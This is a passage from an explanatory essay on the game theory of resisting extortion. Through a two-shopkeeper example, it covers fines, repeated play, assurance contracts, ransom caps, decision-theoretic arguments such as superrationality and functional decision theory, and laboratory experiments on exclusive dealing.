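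Whether fines prevent defection can depend on who receives the money. Fligler gives an example with three players, each of whom owes the others a fine of 2 for defecting. That is enough to keep any one of them from defecting alone, but if all three defect, the fines cancel out, so joint defection remains an equilibrium. In another example, a player would receive so much from a neighbour's fine that she can pay him to defect and leave them both better off. Fligler therefore wants the players to give up the money altogether, which requires an outsider who can collect or destroy it and make sure that none of them keeps it. The shopkeepers may have no such outsider, and a fine is harsh on someone who paid under threat of violence.

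### Repeated play

If the extortionist comes every month, the shopkeepers can punish each other for paying, even without a contract. Each refuses until one of them pays, and after that both pay every month. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash described this strategy, now known as the grim trigger, in comments on a draft of Flood's report on the 1950 experiment. He noted that it is an equilibrium when the game has no fixed end. If the shopkeepers knew which month was the last, they would have no future cooperation to protect in that month, and so none to protect in the month before it either.

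A shopkeeper who breaks ranks loses 4 instead of 5 this month, then 6 instead of 5 every month afterwards. Whether that is worth doing depends on the discount factor, δ. Steady refusal costs 5/(1 − δ) in total, while paying costs 4 + 6δ/(1 − δ). Refusing is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 1/2.

The discount factor also reflects the chance that the demand will be repeated. A shopkeeper who values next month at 95 per cent of this one, but thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the extortionist will have left town by then, has a discount factor of 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 and should pay.

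The extortionist can raise the threshold to (T − R + b)/(T − P + b) by promising a bonus, b, to anyone who pays alone. The threshold is then 3/4 for a bonus of 2 and 9/10 for a bonus of 8. As with his earlier offer of a refund, he owes nothing if both shopkeepers pay.

Even a bonus that he has to pay can be a good investment. At a discount factor of 0.9, a bonus of slightly more than 8 breaks the refusal. He pays it once and then collects 4 a month, which is worth 36 to him if he is as patient as the shopkeepers. In general, the bonus must exceed (2δ − 1)/(1 − δ), and the later tribute is worth 4δ/(1 − δ), which is always more. So if people believe his promises, he can always afford to break this kind of refusal. If the shopkeepers went back to refusing after a few months, he would gain less from the bonus, but the punishment that held them together would also be weaker.

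Repetition turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, since a shopkeeper who expects the other to pay every month should pay too. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, use a stricter test, under which the grim trigger must be the better choice for someone who thinks the other player is equally likely to follow it or to defect every time. Here the grim trigger passes only if the discount factor is at least 7/8, or 9/10 with the bonus of 2. At a discount factor of 3/4 and no bonus, a shopkeeper has to be 75 per cent sure that the other will follow the grim trigger. They report that many people in experiments defect even when cooperation is a possible equilibrium.

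A larger group may need less patience. On the street of ten, with a tribute of 8, each shopkeeper loses 9 by paying alone, 10 if all refuse and 18 if all pay, so the threshold is only 1/9. But a single payment now ends the refusal for everybody. If each shopkeeper independently holds firm in any given month with a probability of 95 per cent, the chance that all ten do is about 60 per cent. The shopkeepers also have to find out who paid. Wolitzky (2022) emphasises in *Cooperation in Large Societies* that cooperation in large populations depends on what people can observe and which punishments are feasible. The extortionist can also remember who refused last month and start with them.

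### Pledges that bind only if others sign

A shopkeeper who unconditionally promises to refuse risks losing 12. A conditional commitment, which binds only if enough others make it too, avoids this risk. For example, the shopkeepers could draw up a pledge to refuse that carries a penalty of 7 for paying and takes effect only if both sign.

| | Other signs | Other does not sign |
|---|---|---|
| **Sign** | −5 | −6 |
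| **Do not sign** | −6 | −6 |

The pledge is void unless both shopkeepers sign, and if it is void, both pay the extortionist as before. Signing is therefore never worse than not signing, and it is better if the other shopkeeper signs. Fligler calls signing a strictly dominant strategy, but by a special definition that compares the equilibria with and without the contract. In the usual sense it is weakly dominant, because signing makes no difference if the other shopkeeper doesn't sign. So it is also an equilibrium for neither to sign, though a fragile one.

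Economists call this device an assurance contract. Marginal Revolution's *Assurance Contracts* (2005) gives the example of someone who agrees to help pay for a lighthouse if and only if enough others agree. The website Fundable held such contributions in escrow and returned them if the group missed its target.

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, adds a bonus for those who sign if the contract fails. Suppose a sponsor promises 1 to any shopkeeper who signs the pledge when the other does not. A lone signer then loses 5 instead of 6, so signing is better whatever the other does. If both sign, the sponsor pays nothing. Dal Bó's property developer used the same method against the agents by promising a large payment that fell due only in circumstances her offer prevented. In experiments by Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, the best-designed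 bonuses nearly doubled the success rate of crowdfunding campaigns at very low cost. Donors to these campaigns are not being threatened, so the result may not carry over to resisting threats.

The agents also don't need a separate penalty if they can commit to react to each other. Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2025), in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, propose using smart contracts for this, programs on a blockchain that nobody can alter once they are running. Each player deposits money and submits a rule for what to do given what the others do. If both shopkeepers could commit to the rule "do what the other does", neither could end up refusing alone. A shopkeeper who switched to always paying would make the other pay too, and would lose 6 instead of 5.

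For larger groups whose members can each contribute a little or a lot, Gudmundsson and Hougaard suggest that each member match the average contribution of the others, rounded down. Suppose three traders can each resist at a level from 0 to 3, and one of them commits to 0. The other two start at 3, drop to 1 because the average they face is 1.5, and then drop to 0 because the average is 0.5, so the free rider has no contributions left to benefit from. The method suits investments, because a program can transfer money it already holds. But a program can't stop a shopkeeper from handing over cash from the till, and it can take his deposit only if it can reliably detect that he did.

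Enforcement is the weak point of any pledge. Without a penalty, two shopkeepers who have signed are back in the original game, where each saves 1 by paying. If signers can withdraw, the cost of withdrawing acts as the penalty. At 0.5 the pledge changes nothing, and at 3 it produces a stag hunt. A penalty of 6 is needed to make refusing the better choice whatever the other shopkeeper does, and a promised bonus of 8 for a lone payer raises that to 9.

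Rewards for committing to cooperate can create another loophole. *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (2025) models people who can commit to cooperate but can also decline to play. If an institution rewards everyone who commits and does not defect, some people commit, collect the reward and then decline to play. Rewarding only those who commit and then cooperate prevents this "opportunistic exit" and produces more cooperation.

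The extortionist can also pay a shopkeeper not to sign the pledge. With two shopkeepers, slightly more than 1 is enough, and he then collects 4 from the two of them. On the street of ten, one holdout costs him a little over 8 and brings in 80. A pledge that takes effect with nine signatures can survive a holdout, but each of the nine then loses 12.1 while the tenth pays the extortionist and loses only 9, so every shopkeeper would rather be the tenth. Signing a pledge that fails is also dangerous if the extortionist finds the list. Organisers can reduce this danger by keeping the names secret until they have enough of them.

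### Sharing the loss

The pledge table assumes that each shopkeeper is equally likely to be the victim. Suppose instead that the extortionist announces that he will wreck the corner shop first. Joint refusal now costs its owner 10 and his neighbour nothing, while joint submission still costs each of them 6. The corner shopkeeper won't sign, just as a defendant first on the prosecutor's list wouldn't. But compared with joint submission, joint refusal saves the neighbour 6 and costs the corner shopkeeper only 4 more, so the neighbour can promise to pay him 5 if his shop is wrecked. Each then loses 5 instead of 6, so both have reason to sign.

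Such a promise can also replace the penalty. Suppose each shopkeeper agrees to bear half of the other's loss, even if he has paid the extortionist himself. Refusing alone now costs 7 instead of 12, and paying alone costs 9 instead of 4. The game becomes a stag hunt, in which a shopkeeper does better to refuse if he is more than 20 per cent sure that the other will refuse. But it is hard to collect the 5 from a shopkeeper who has already paid the extortionist.

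A fund that covers only those who refuse is easier to run, and it may be enough for people who fear ruin. When the tribute is 4, paying alone costs a shopkeeper 6. If he dreads an even chance of losing 10 as much as a certain loss of 7, he will pay even if he trusts his neighbour to refuse. If both refuse and pool their losses, each loses a certain 5, which is less than the cost of paying alone.

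Mutual defence reduces the losses from joint refusal. If two refusers guard each other's shops and halve the extortionist's chance of success, each expects to lose 2.5 plus the cost of standing guard. Giving in while the other refuses means losing 4, so the dilemma becomes a stag hunt if guarding costs less than 1.5. Each refuser also takes on the other's quarrels, including those unrelated to the extortionist.

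### Equal terms and secret votes

An extortionist would ignore a rule that he treat everyone alike, but a monopolist, a company settling lawsuits or a government might have to obey one. The shopkeeper example shows how much such a rule can matter. With a selective offer, the extortionist can demand 7.9 from each shopkeeper and promise a refund of 5 to anyone who pays alone. Paying is then dominant, and he collects 15.8. If he has to offer a refund to everybody or nobody, he can be sure of no more than nearly 6, the same as with no refund.

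Requiring the company to make equal offers leaves the stag hunt in place and can make its bad equilibrium worse. In Spier and Che's example, unequal offers let the company settle for about 10 in total with three plaintiffs who could have won 18 together. If its offers must be equal, plaintiffs who trust each other will hold out for 18. But a plaintiff who expects the other two to settle will accept almost nothing, because suing alone would cost more than she could win. Without trust, the three get close to 0 instead of 10. The rule also gives the company a reason to refuse any one plaintiff a better deal, since it would have to offer the others the same.

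Secret voting has a similar effect on a briber, who cannot pay people according to their votes without knowing how they voted. In Dal Bó's example of the green field, secrecy raises the developer's cost from almost nothing to about 20. But it also hides the voters from the people they answer to. If each neighbour who votes yes in public loses 9 in reputation, the developer has to spend 27, so public voting protects the field better than secrecy. The two protect it equally when the loss is about 6.7. Dal Bó suggests that general elections should therefore be secret, while legislators, whose constituents are watching, may do better to vote in public.

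The neighbours could also switch to unanimity, which forces the developer to compensate all three. Dal Bó assumes that they can vote secretly on the switch after hearing the developer's offers. If the switch needs all three votes, the developer can block it by paying one neighbour 10 in compensation. If any one neighbour can demand unanimity, no sale that does more harm than good goes ahead. But one stubborn neighbour can then also block a sale that would benefit everyone else.

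### Publicity

In a stag hunt, the agents may need only common knowledge, which means that everybody knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. If a shopkeeper tells his neighbour in private that he will refuse, he may still wonder whether she believed him. If both declare it at a public meeting, each hears the other and knows that the other has heard. A law can also create common knowledge, and McAdams argues that this coordinating role deserves more attention. Publicity alone does not solve a prisoner's dilemma, because each agent does better by giving in even when it is certain that the others will refuse.

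People need to know both what they could achieve together and what the others will do. LPE Project's *Defendants United Could Strike the State Blindsided* quotes a Massachusetts judge, Henry Lummus, who wrote in 1937 that defendants who all refused to plead guilty "could break down the administration of criminal justice". His remark did not start a strike. Crespo suggests that organisers warn people which threats and offers to expect, because a predictable opponent is less frightening. That should make each defendant more confident that the others will hold out.

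Publicity can backfire. A meeting lets the extortionist identify those who attend and decide whom to target first. An announcement that half the street already pays may lead the other half to pay as well.

### Bans on paying

A legal ban on paying can work like the shopkeepers' penalty, but nobody has to sign it. If the fine for paying the extortionist is above 6 and the police can detect payments, refusing is the dominant strategy. The ban also covers the corner shopkeeper, who would not have signed a pledge. If the extortionist sees that he can't collect anything, he may not come, in which case the shopkeepers lose nothing.

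This protects people by taking away an option, which can seem paradoxical. Threatening a shopkeeper is worthwhile if the shopkeeper is free to pay. Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict*, in a passage he quotes in his later note *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, that in bargaining "weakness is often strength, freedom may be freedom to capitulate".

But people want different things before and after an attack. The blog post *Pirates and Negotiations* (Dorf on Law, 2008) observes that the same person can sensibly want a firm policy of never paying pirates, to protect future victims, and then want to pay once pirates have seized a family member. If the extortionist wrecks the corner shop despite the ban, its owner loses 10, when paying 2 would have saved it. *Reason and Morals in Hostage Negotiations* (Finkelstein, 2016) describes a long-standing American ban on negotiating with hostage-takers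 that applied even to the hostage's family, and calls its results often tragic.

A ban on paying also fails if whoever makes the demand doesn't know about it, doesn't believe it, or wants something other than money. Victims may pay in secret, and the extortionist can then threaten to report them. A fine between 1 and 6 only turns the dilemma into a stag hunt, and shopkeepers who don't trust each other will pay both the tribute and the fine. Historical evidence is needed to tell whether bans have reduced kidnapping in practice.

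A rule can also limit payments instead of banning them. The Mishnah, an early code of Jewish law, forbids a community to ransom captives for more than their value. *The Ransom Cap* (Dewan, 2026) models this rule as a community's defence against its own compassion, since a family will pay more than the whole community can afford. In an invented example based on the model, losing a captive costs the community 60, and captors are equally likely to demand any amount from 0 to 100. Captures become about 2 per cent more frequent for each 1 that captors expect to receive per capture. The table shows total costs divided by the number of captures that would occur if nobody paid.

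| Highest ransom the community pays | Cost if ransoms don't attract captors | Cost if they do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a ban) | 60 | 60 |
| 31 | 46 | 51 |
| 60 | 42 | 60 |
| 100 (no limit) | 50 | 136 |

If ransoms attract no additional captors, the community should pay any demand up to 60, the value of the captive. If ransoms do attract more captors, the best cap is about 31. A ban on ransoms is worse than this cap because some captors ask for little and because, in the model, some captures would happen even if nobody ever paid.

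A captor who knows the cap will demand that amount, so Dewan also considers captors who act strategically. The best rule is then to pay what the captor could get by selling the captive elsewhere, such as in a slave market. This frees the captive without making kidnapping more profitable than it already was. If nobody else would buy the captive, that price is zero, so a ban is best. The shopkeepers' extortionist is in this position, because nobody else will pay him for leaving their shops alone.

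Medieval authorities disagreed about whether a rich man could ransom himself for any sum. Rashi allowed it because the money was his own. Ramban did not, because a high ransom encourages captors no matter who pays it, which puts other people at risk. Dewan adds that an exemption for private money would lead captors to target the wealthy. The thirteenth-century rabbi Meir of Rothenburg, himself a captive, refused to let his community ransom him for a similar reason.

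Kidnap insurance spreads the cost of paying ransoms rather than the losses from refusing to pay, so it could easily drive ransoms up. According to the chapter *The Price of a Life*, outsize ransoms can set off a cycle of more kidnappings and higher demands, and kidnapping specialists have a bargaining method meant to keep prices stable. Kidnappers release hostages only when they think they have got all they can, so the family has to convince them that the money has run out. This limits the effect on later kidnappings and ransoms without abandoning the captive, but he may be held longer.

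### When refusal harms outsiders

Firms that fix prices are in the same position as the shopkeepers. Each would gain by undercutting the others, and all earn more if none does. Penalties, repeated play and pledges can help them keep to their agreement, but their customers lose more than the firms gain. The same is true of two criminals who both keep silent about a crime that has a victim. Even a refusal that looks harmless can do harm. If the developer's houses were worth 50 to their future residents, the three neighbours, who would lose 30 from the sale, would be blocking a sale that does more good than harm.

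In such cases the public should want the demanding party to win, and the selective offer becomes a useful tool. Cooter and Garoupa (2014), in *A Disruption Mechanism for Bribes*, propose that the state offer amnesty and a bounty to whichever party to a bribe first gets the other punished. Suppose the bribe is 100 and the bounty 150. An official who takes the bribe then gains more by reporting it than by keeping it. The would-be briber can foresee this and does not offer the bribe, so the state does not have to pay the bounty. However, officials may invite bribes just to report them.

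## Whether rational agents can refuse without enforcement

Penalties, pledges and repeated play can all keep the two shopkeepers refusing. Suppose instead that the extortionist will come only once, no promise between them is binding, and nobody will punish either of them for paying. As before, a shopkeeper loses 4 by paying alone, 5 if both refuse, 6 if both pay and 12 by refusing alone. Philosophers and game theorists disagree about whether a rational shopkeeper could refuse.

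### The case for submitting

The standard answer is that a rational shopkeeper pays, because paying is his dominant strategy and nothing he does can change what his neighbour decides. This is the reasoning of causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it would cause. Two shopkeepers who follow it lose 6 each when they could have lost 5 by both refusing, but on this view neither has made a mistake, because neither could have made the other refuse.

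*Why all the fuss?* (Binmore, 2015) defends this analysis and calls it trivial. As a child, the economist Ken Binmore heard his mother ask what would happen if everybody behaved as badly as he did, and thought, "I am not everybody; I am just me." Binmore finds his mother's mistake in Kant too, who told people to act only on principles that they could will everyone to follow. He thinks people find the mistake tempting because in some circumstances, such as a stag hunt, what everybody is doing really is a good reason to do the same.

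Some theorists say that a rational player can't cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma by definition, because the payoffs already express what the player would choose. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, rejects this argument. The payoffs can record which outcome a person would pick if the decision were theirs alone, which leaves open what they should do when the outcome also depends on someone else.

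### Superrationality

In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) argues that rational players would cooperate. If reasoning alone settles what to do, it must give every rational person the same answer, just as everyone who correctly divides 507 by 13 gets 39. The players will therefore all cooperate or all defect. Each prefers that all cooperate, so each should cooperate. Hofstadter calls people superrational if they reason this way and rely on each other to do so.

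The argument does not assume that one person's choice affects another's. A schoolgirl who corrects her answer from 49 to 39 doesn't change the answer of a boy doing the same sum in another state. She only learns what answer he will get if he does the sum correctly.

In 1983 Hofstadter put the problem to twenty friends in a letter, with prize money from *Scientific American*. Each had to choose C (cooperate) or D (defect) without consulting anyone, and that one choice applied to their pairings with all nineteen others. Two cooperators each earned $3 from their pairing, and two defectors each earned $1. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned $5 and the cooperator nothing. Each player would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected.

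Hofstadter expected most of the twenty players to cooperate, but fourteen defected and got $43 each, while the six cooperators got $15 each. Any one of the six would have gotten $39 by defecting. Sidney Nagel lost sleep over the choice and wanted to cooperate, but defected because his decision could not affect anyone else's. Robert Axelrod, known for showing how well cooperation can do in repeated play, defected without regret.

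The cooperators whose reasons Hofstadter reports did not use his argument either. Charles Brenner didn't want to go on record as a defector, and Chris Morgan tossed a coin. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would feel better with $3 earned by cooperating than with $10 earned by defecting.

Scott Buresh came closest to Hofstadter's reasoning. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, guessed that about a third of the others would cooperate, and was almost exactly right. He then defected, because defecting paid about three times as much against that many cooperators. He had used his own inclinations as evidence about what the others would do, but he didn't treat his final choice as evidence too.

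Hofstadter's result is weak evidence about victims of extortion, because his players were twenty friends playing for small sums, and nobody was threatening them. It does show a practical weakness in the argument, which works only among people who expect each other to accept it. Hofstadter picked these friends for their intelligence, and most of them did not accept it.

The logician Bob Wolf, who favoured defecting, gave Hofstadter a second puzzle, in which the only reason to defect is doubt about the others. Each of twenty people can push a button and receive $100. If nobody pushes, they each get $1,000, but if anybody does, those who held back get nothing. This is a stag hunt. Hofstadter worried that a slight doubt would grow as each person realised that the others must be doubting too, but pushing is better only if the doubt is large enough. Someone who thinks each of the other nineteen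 has an independent 95 per cent chance of holding back has a 38 per cent chance of getting the $1,000 by holding back, and should do so. At 85 per cent, that chance is below 5 per cent, and pushing is better.

Superrational shopkeepers should also refuse every time rather than only sometimes. If each refuses with the same probability p, each expects to lose 6 + 4p − 5p². That loss is 6 if they always pay and 5 if they always refuse, but it rises to 6.8 when p is 0.4. They do better than always paying only if they refuse more than 80 per cent of the time.

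Binmore calls the argument from like-minded players the Symmetry Fallacy. A causal theorist can agree that rational shopkeepers will choose alike, but hold that they will both pay. The theorist disputes the next step, in which each shopkeeper compares "we both refuse" with "we both pay" as though he were choosing between them. If paying is the only rational choice, two rational shopkeepers could never both refuse.

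### How alike the agents must be

If we restate the argument in terms of evidence, the agents need not be exactly alike. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the act he would be gladdest to learn he had chosen, given everything the act is evidence for. If a shopkeeper thinks that he and his neighbour tend to choose alike, his refusal is evidence to him that she will refuse too.

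Let q be the probability that she makes the same choice as he does, whichever it is. His expected loss is then

- 5q + 12(1 − q) = 12 − 7q if he refuses
- 6q + 4(1 − q) = 4 + 2q if he pays.

Refusing is better when q is above 8/9, or about 89 per cent. In Hofstadter's game the threshold is 71 per cent, because cooperating against a defector loses less there. For the shopkeepers, the threshold depends on the tribute. If the tribute is just above 1, the chance that they match must be almost 100 per cent, but if it is 3, a 78 per cent chance is enough.

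Philosophers often use examples that require much less correlation between the agents' choices. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) describes a person playing against a psychological twin. Both get $1,000,000 if they cooperate and $1,000 if they defect, and a lone defector gets $1,001,000. Cooperating is justified once the chance that their choices match exceeds 50.05 per cent. If an extortionist instead asks for a modest sum and threatens to ruin anyone who refuses alone, a match must be much more likely to justify refusing.

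Likeness is also different from trust. A shopkeeper who is 95 per cent sure that his neighbour will refuse, whatever he does, should pay. He has a reason to refuse only if he thinks the chance of her refusing would be below about 33 per cent if he paid, so his own choice must be strong evidence of hers.

A shopkeeper's own choice gives him less evidence about the other shopkeeper's choice if he learns about hers in some other way. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who reads the replies to a game like Hofstadter's and reliably tells each player what the others have chosen. The players then learn nothing more about the others from their own choices, so defecting is better even if everyone else cooperated. In a stag hunt, the same news would be a reason to cooperate. An extortionist facing shopkeepers who reason evidentially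 could therefore break their refusal by truthfully telling each of them that the other was going to refuse.

Oesterheld accepts the argument in principle but thinks its conditions seldom hold between people on Earth, because we usually have better evidence about others than our own choices provide.

Evidential reasoning can also make an agent submit when there is nothing to gain. In an example that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, a woman hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor then sends her a letter, explaining that it did so because either she has no termites and will pay it $1,000, or she has termites and will not pay. Given the letter, paying would prove that the house has no termites, so under evidential decision theory she should pay. But paying has no effect on whether she has termites, so under causal decision theory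 she should keep the money.

### Dispositions that others can recognise

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier asked which disposition it is rational to have, and derived the rational act from that. A straightforward maximiser always does what is best for herself given the others' choices. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate and defects against the rest. If people can tell the two types apart, constrained maximisers can refuse together, while straightforward maximisers are left to give in.

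How well they must tell them apart depends on the street. Suppose that some fraction r of shopkeepers are constrained maximisers, that each shopkeeper meets the extortionist alongside a neighbour drawn at random, and that everyone pays unless they recognise a partner in refusal. Two constrained maximisers recognise each other with probability a and save 1 each. A constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for her own kind with probability b. She then refuses alone and loses 6 more than if she had paid, while he pays alone and saves 2. Constrained maximisers do better on average if

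a/b > 2 + 6(1 − r)/r.

If half the street are constrained maximisers, they must be more than eight times as likely to recognise each other as to be fooled. If nine in ten are, a ratio of 2.7 is enough. If only one in ten is, the ratio has to exceed 56, so the disposition is hardest to establish when few people have it.

In *Why do people cooperate?*, Binmore (2006) doubts that people can read one another this well. Game theorists call the idea the Transparent Disposition Fallacy, and Binmore says any newspaper has plenty of stories of successful deceit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that firms and countries may be easier to read than individuals, since they may have to deliberate in public before they act. Another problem it raises is why anyone should expect a player to carry out an intention that she would do better to drop. This problem disappears if the players are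 fixed programs. The philosopher Peter Danielson wrote a program that approximates constrained maximisation. It cooperates with copies of itself and defects against programs that always defect.

The calculation above also treats r as given. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that Gauthier's argument works only for a single rational actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. If everybody on the street is choosing a disposition at once, nobody can treat the others' dispositions as given.

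Sugden reads constrained maximisation as a kind of team reasoning, in which people ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what the others will do?" In a simpler game, two footballers have a 10 per cent chance of a goal if both go left, an 11 per cent chance if both go right, and no chance if they split up. They should both go right. Yet a player who asks only what is best given his teammate's choice has no decisive reason to go right until he knows that she will, and she is in the same position. If they ask what they should do as a team, both have a decisive reason to go right. It is harder to say whether the shopkeepers are a team in this sense, because each could gain by leaving the team.

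### The argument from policy

A person expected to refuse may receive fewer threats. Yudkowsky and Soares build a theory of rational choice that takes account of this. Under functional decision theory, an agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed procedure and chooses the output that would have the best results. A twin's choice, or an accurate prediction of the agent's choice, can depend on the same procedure. Twins who reason alike therefore cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. In the paper's blackmail example, a woman who may have termites in her house receives a letter demanding $1,000. Whether she has termites does not depend on the procedure, so she keeps her money.

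In their main example of a threat, a blackmailer has a secret that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it came out. She has a program that will publish it unless the victim pays $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She predicts the victim's behaviour perfectly and starts the program only if she expects payment. A victim who follows causal or evidential decision theory would pay $1,000 to avoid losing $1,000,000, so the blackmailer starts the program. A victim who follows functional decision theory would refuse, so she leaves him alone.

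If the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes, a refuser will occasionally lose the $1,000,000. Refusing is still the better policy if the blackmailer wrongly targets refusers less than 0.1 per cent of the time, since the expected loss is then below $1,000. In general, the chance of error must be smaller than the demand divided by the threatened loss. This is another reason small demands are harder to resist. For a lone shopkeeper facing a demand of 2 and a threatened loss of 10, the limit is 20 per cent.

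Yudkowsky and Soares say that a victim should refuse even after receiving the letter, knowing that the blackmailer has made a mistake. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, finds this absurd. Suppose you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you are certain that nothing like this will ever happen to you again. People who refuse may get fewer such letters, but Schwarz argues that "not being blackmailed isn't on the table" once you have received one.

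Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on functional decision theory for a philosophy journal, concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that their agents end up richer, but this depends on which people we compare. Among people who have already received a blackmail letter, those who pay do better. Over a lifetime, those who would refuse may do better because they get fewer letters. An engineer designing an agent would care about the lifetime total, but even that depends on the agent's surroundings, since somebody might set out to punish agents who follow functional decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares set such cases aside as unfair because the agent is punished for its theory rather than its choice, but they admit that they have no precise definition of fairness.

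Schwarz also objects that the theory relies on what would be true if a mathematical function had a different output than it does, but doesn't explain how to work that out.

Both sides can agree that an agent benefits from becoming a refuser before any threat arrives. In the blackmail example, a causal agent would buy a binding commitment to refuse. They disagree about an agent who made no such commitment and has now received the letter.

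The demanding party can use the argument from policy too. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on when threats work, considers two agents who can predict each other perfectly. If the victim is certain to refuse, the threat is pointless. But the threatener could equally be certain to carry out the threat after any refusal, in which case the victim gives in. The essay finds no obvious solution even in this idealised case.

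### Deterring the extortionist and being matched by the neighbour

Refusal without enforcement can benefit an agent in two ways, and either can happen without the other. It may deter the demanding party from making the threat, or the other victims may refuse too. The blackmailer's victim is the only victim, so only deterrence can help him. The two courtiers competing for an office worth 10, who each lose 3 by showing deference, have nobody to deter, because the ruler will fill the office anyway. They can still gain if both refuse. By the same calculation as for the shopkeepers, a courtier who follows evidential decision theory should refuse to defer if the chance that the other will choose alike is above 70 per cent.

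The shopkeepers might benefit from both. Suppose one has a reputation for never paying and his neighbour always pays. If the extortionist leaves him alone, he loses the 2 that his neighbour's payment costs him. If the extortionist wrecks his shop, he loses 12. Paying would cost him 6, so the reputation is worth having if it keeps the extortionist away more than 60 per cent of the time.

But an extortionist with a whole street to collect from is harder to deter than a lone blackmailer. The blackmailer loses $1,000,000 by carrying out her threat. On the street of ten, with a tribute of 8, wrecking one refuser's shop may keep the other nine paying a total of 72. Even if one shopkeeper deters the extortionist, the neighbours may not benefit, since extortionists look for the people they think most likely to give in. Matched refusal helps everyone who takes part, even if the extortionist cannot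 be deterred.

Schwarz suggests that people may refuse because they care about more than their own losses. This reason is simpler, and causal decision theory can accept it. A proud victim might rather suffer than give in. For the shopkeepers, a dislike of giving in works like a penalty for paying, and has to be just as large to have the same effect.

Concern for the neighbour can have a similar effect. If each shopkeeper gives the other's losses more than one seventh the weight of his own, he will refuse when he expects her to refuse, because paying would save him 1 and cost her 7. The game is then a stag hunt, but the shopkeepers still need to trust each other. Even one who cares half as much about his neighbour as about himself should refuse only if he is more than two thirds sure that she will. Binmore thinks that rational players of a true prisoner's dilemma defect, but accepts that most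 people will make small sacrifices for strangers. Here, a shopkeeper whose neighbour refuses gives up 1 by refusing too.

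## Laboratory experiments

Economists have paid students to play games against a demanding party to see how often people trust each other enough to refuse. In several of these games, students refuse more often than they would if they cared only about their own money, and joint refusal becomes much more common when they can talk to each other. The demanding party still usually gets what it demands.

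None of the experiments exactly reproduces the two shopkeepers' prisoner's dilemma. Some are stag hunts, and in others submission is dominant for one agent but not for the other.

### Sellers and buyers

Exclusive contracts are easy to study in a laboratory because the theory requires only a seller and two buyers. If a rival needs both buyers as customers, the seller can keep it out by signing just one.

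Landeo and Spier (2009), also titled *Naked Exclusion*, varied whether the buyers could talk and whether the seller had to treat them equally. With equal offers, the buyers are in a stag hunt. When they could exchange non-binding messages before deciding, the seller kept the rival out less often and offered them better terms. When the seller could offer the buyers different terms, talking protected them less, exclusion was more common, and sellers often made divide-and-conquer offers.

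Landeo and Spier also found that secret offers made it harder for the seller to exclude the rival profitably. Buyers gave in more often when another person chose the offers than when the experimenters fixed the payoffs. Perhaps the buyers took an offer as evidence that the seller expected it to work, as Rasmusen and colleagues had suggested customers might. Landeo and Spier's *Exclusive Dealing and Market Foreclosure* (2012) added a fourth person, who played the rival and made no decisions. Buyers who could communicate with the rival were better at refusing together.

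Boone, Müller and Suetens (2011), in *Naked exclusion in the lab*, tested whether a seller does better by approaching buyers one at a time. They recruited 198 students in Copenhagen, who each played twenty rounds with changing partners and earned about €19 in 90 minutes. If both buyers refused, each got 500 points and the seller got 50. If either signed, each buyer got 165 plus any payment they had accepted, and the seller got 500 minus the payments. Exclusion therefore left each buyer 335 points worse off before any payment.

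| How the seller made offers | Seller kept the rival out | Average total payment when it did | Prediction from theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal offers, both at once | 53% | 286 | Anything from never to always |
| Unequal offers allowed, both at once | 59% | 254 | Always, for 336 at most |
| One at a time, second buyer sees the first offer | 81% | 248 | Always, for 1 at most |
| One at a time, first offer secret | 74% | 261 | Always, for 1 at most |

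When both buyers are offered x points, each should refuse if she thinks the other will refuse with a probability above x/335. The average offer was 194 points, which puts that threshold at 58 per cent. Buyers refused 65 per cent of the time, so refusing was slightly the better choice.

Letting sellers make unequal offers added little by itself, and the difference between 53 and 59 per cent was not statistically significant. Only 27 per cent of sellers' pairs of offers used divide and conquer, and those earned them 119 points on average, compared with 183 for other pairs. A seller who pays 336 for one signature has only 164 left. Buyers who were offered more than 335 still refused 29 per cent of the time, although signing would have earned them more whatever the other buyer did.

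Sellers did better by approaching buyers one at a time, but they still had to pay. In theory, the first buyer signs for almost nothing because she knows the seller can otherwise buy the second buyer's signature for 336 points. In the experiment, first buyers almost never accepted 35 points or less, and sellers offered them about 184 on average.

The first buyers were right to hold out. After a first buyer refused, some sellers offered the second buyer too little, and second buyers rejected more than a quarter of the offers above 335 points. First buyers who refused therefore got the rival's lower price 49 per cent of the time when their offers were public and 57 per cent when they were secret. This made refusing worth about 164 points with public offers and 191 with secret ones, close to what sellers were offering.

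The theory failed at its last step. If the second buyer turns down an offer of 346, she loses 11 points, spares the first buyer a loss of 335 and makes the seller lose 104. A little goodwill towards the other buyer, or spite towards the seller, is enough to make her refuse. Boone and colleagues compare the buyers to people in bargaining experiments who reject a small share of a sum of money even though they then get nothing. The published version, *Naked exclusion in the lab* (2014), shows that the theory fits the behaviour much better if it allows for higher payments making buyers more likely to sign.

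The buyers' past experience also mattered. In an earlier set of sessions, all subjects started with equal offers, under which buyers did fairly well. Approaching buyers one at a time afterwards no longer increased exclusion, unless the first offer was secret. Boone and colleagues suggest that the good results had raised the buyers' expectations, which fits McAdams's argument that history can determine which equilibrium people reach.

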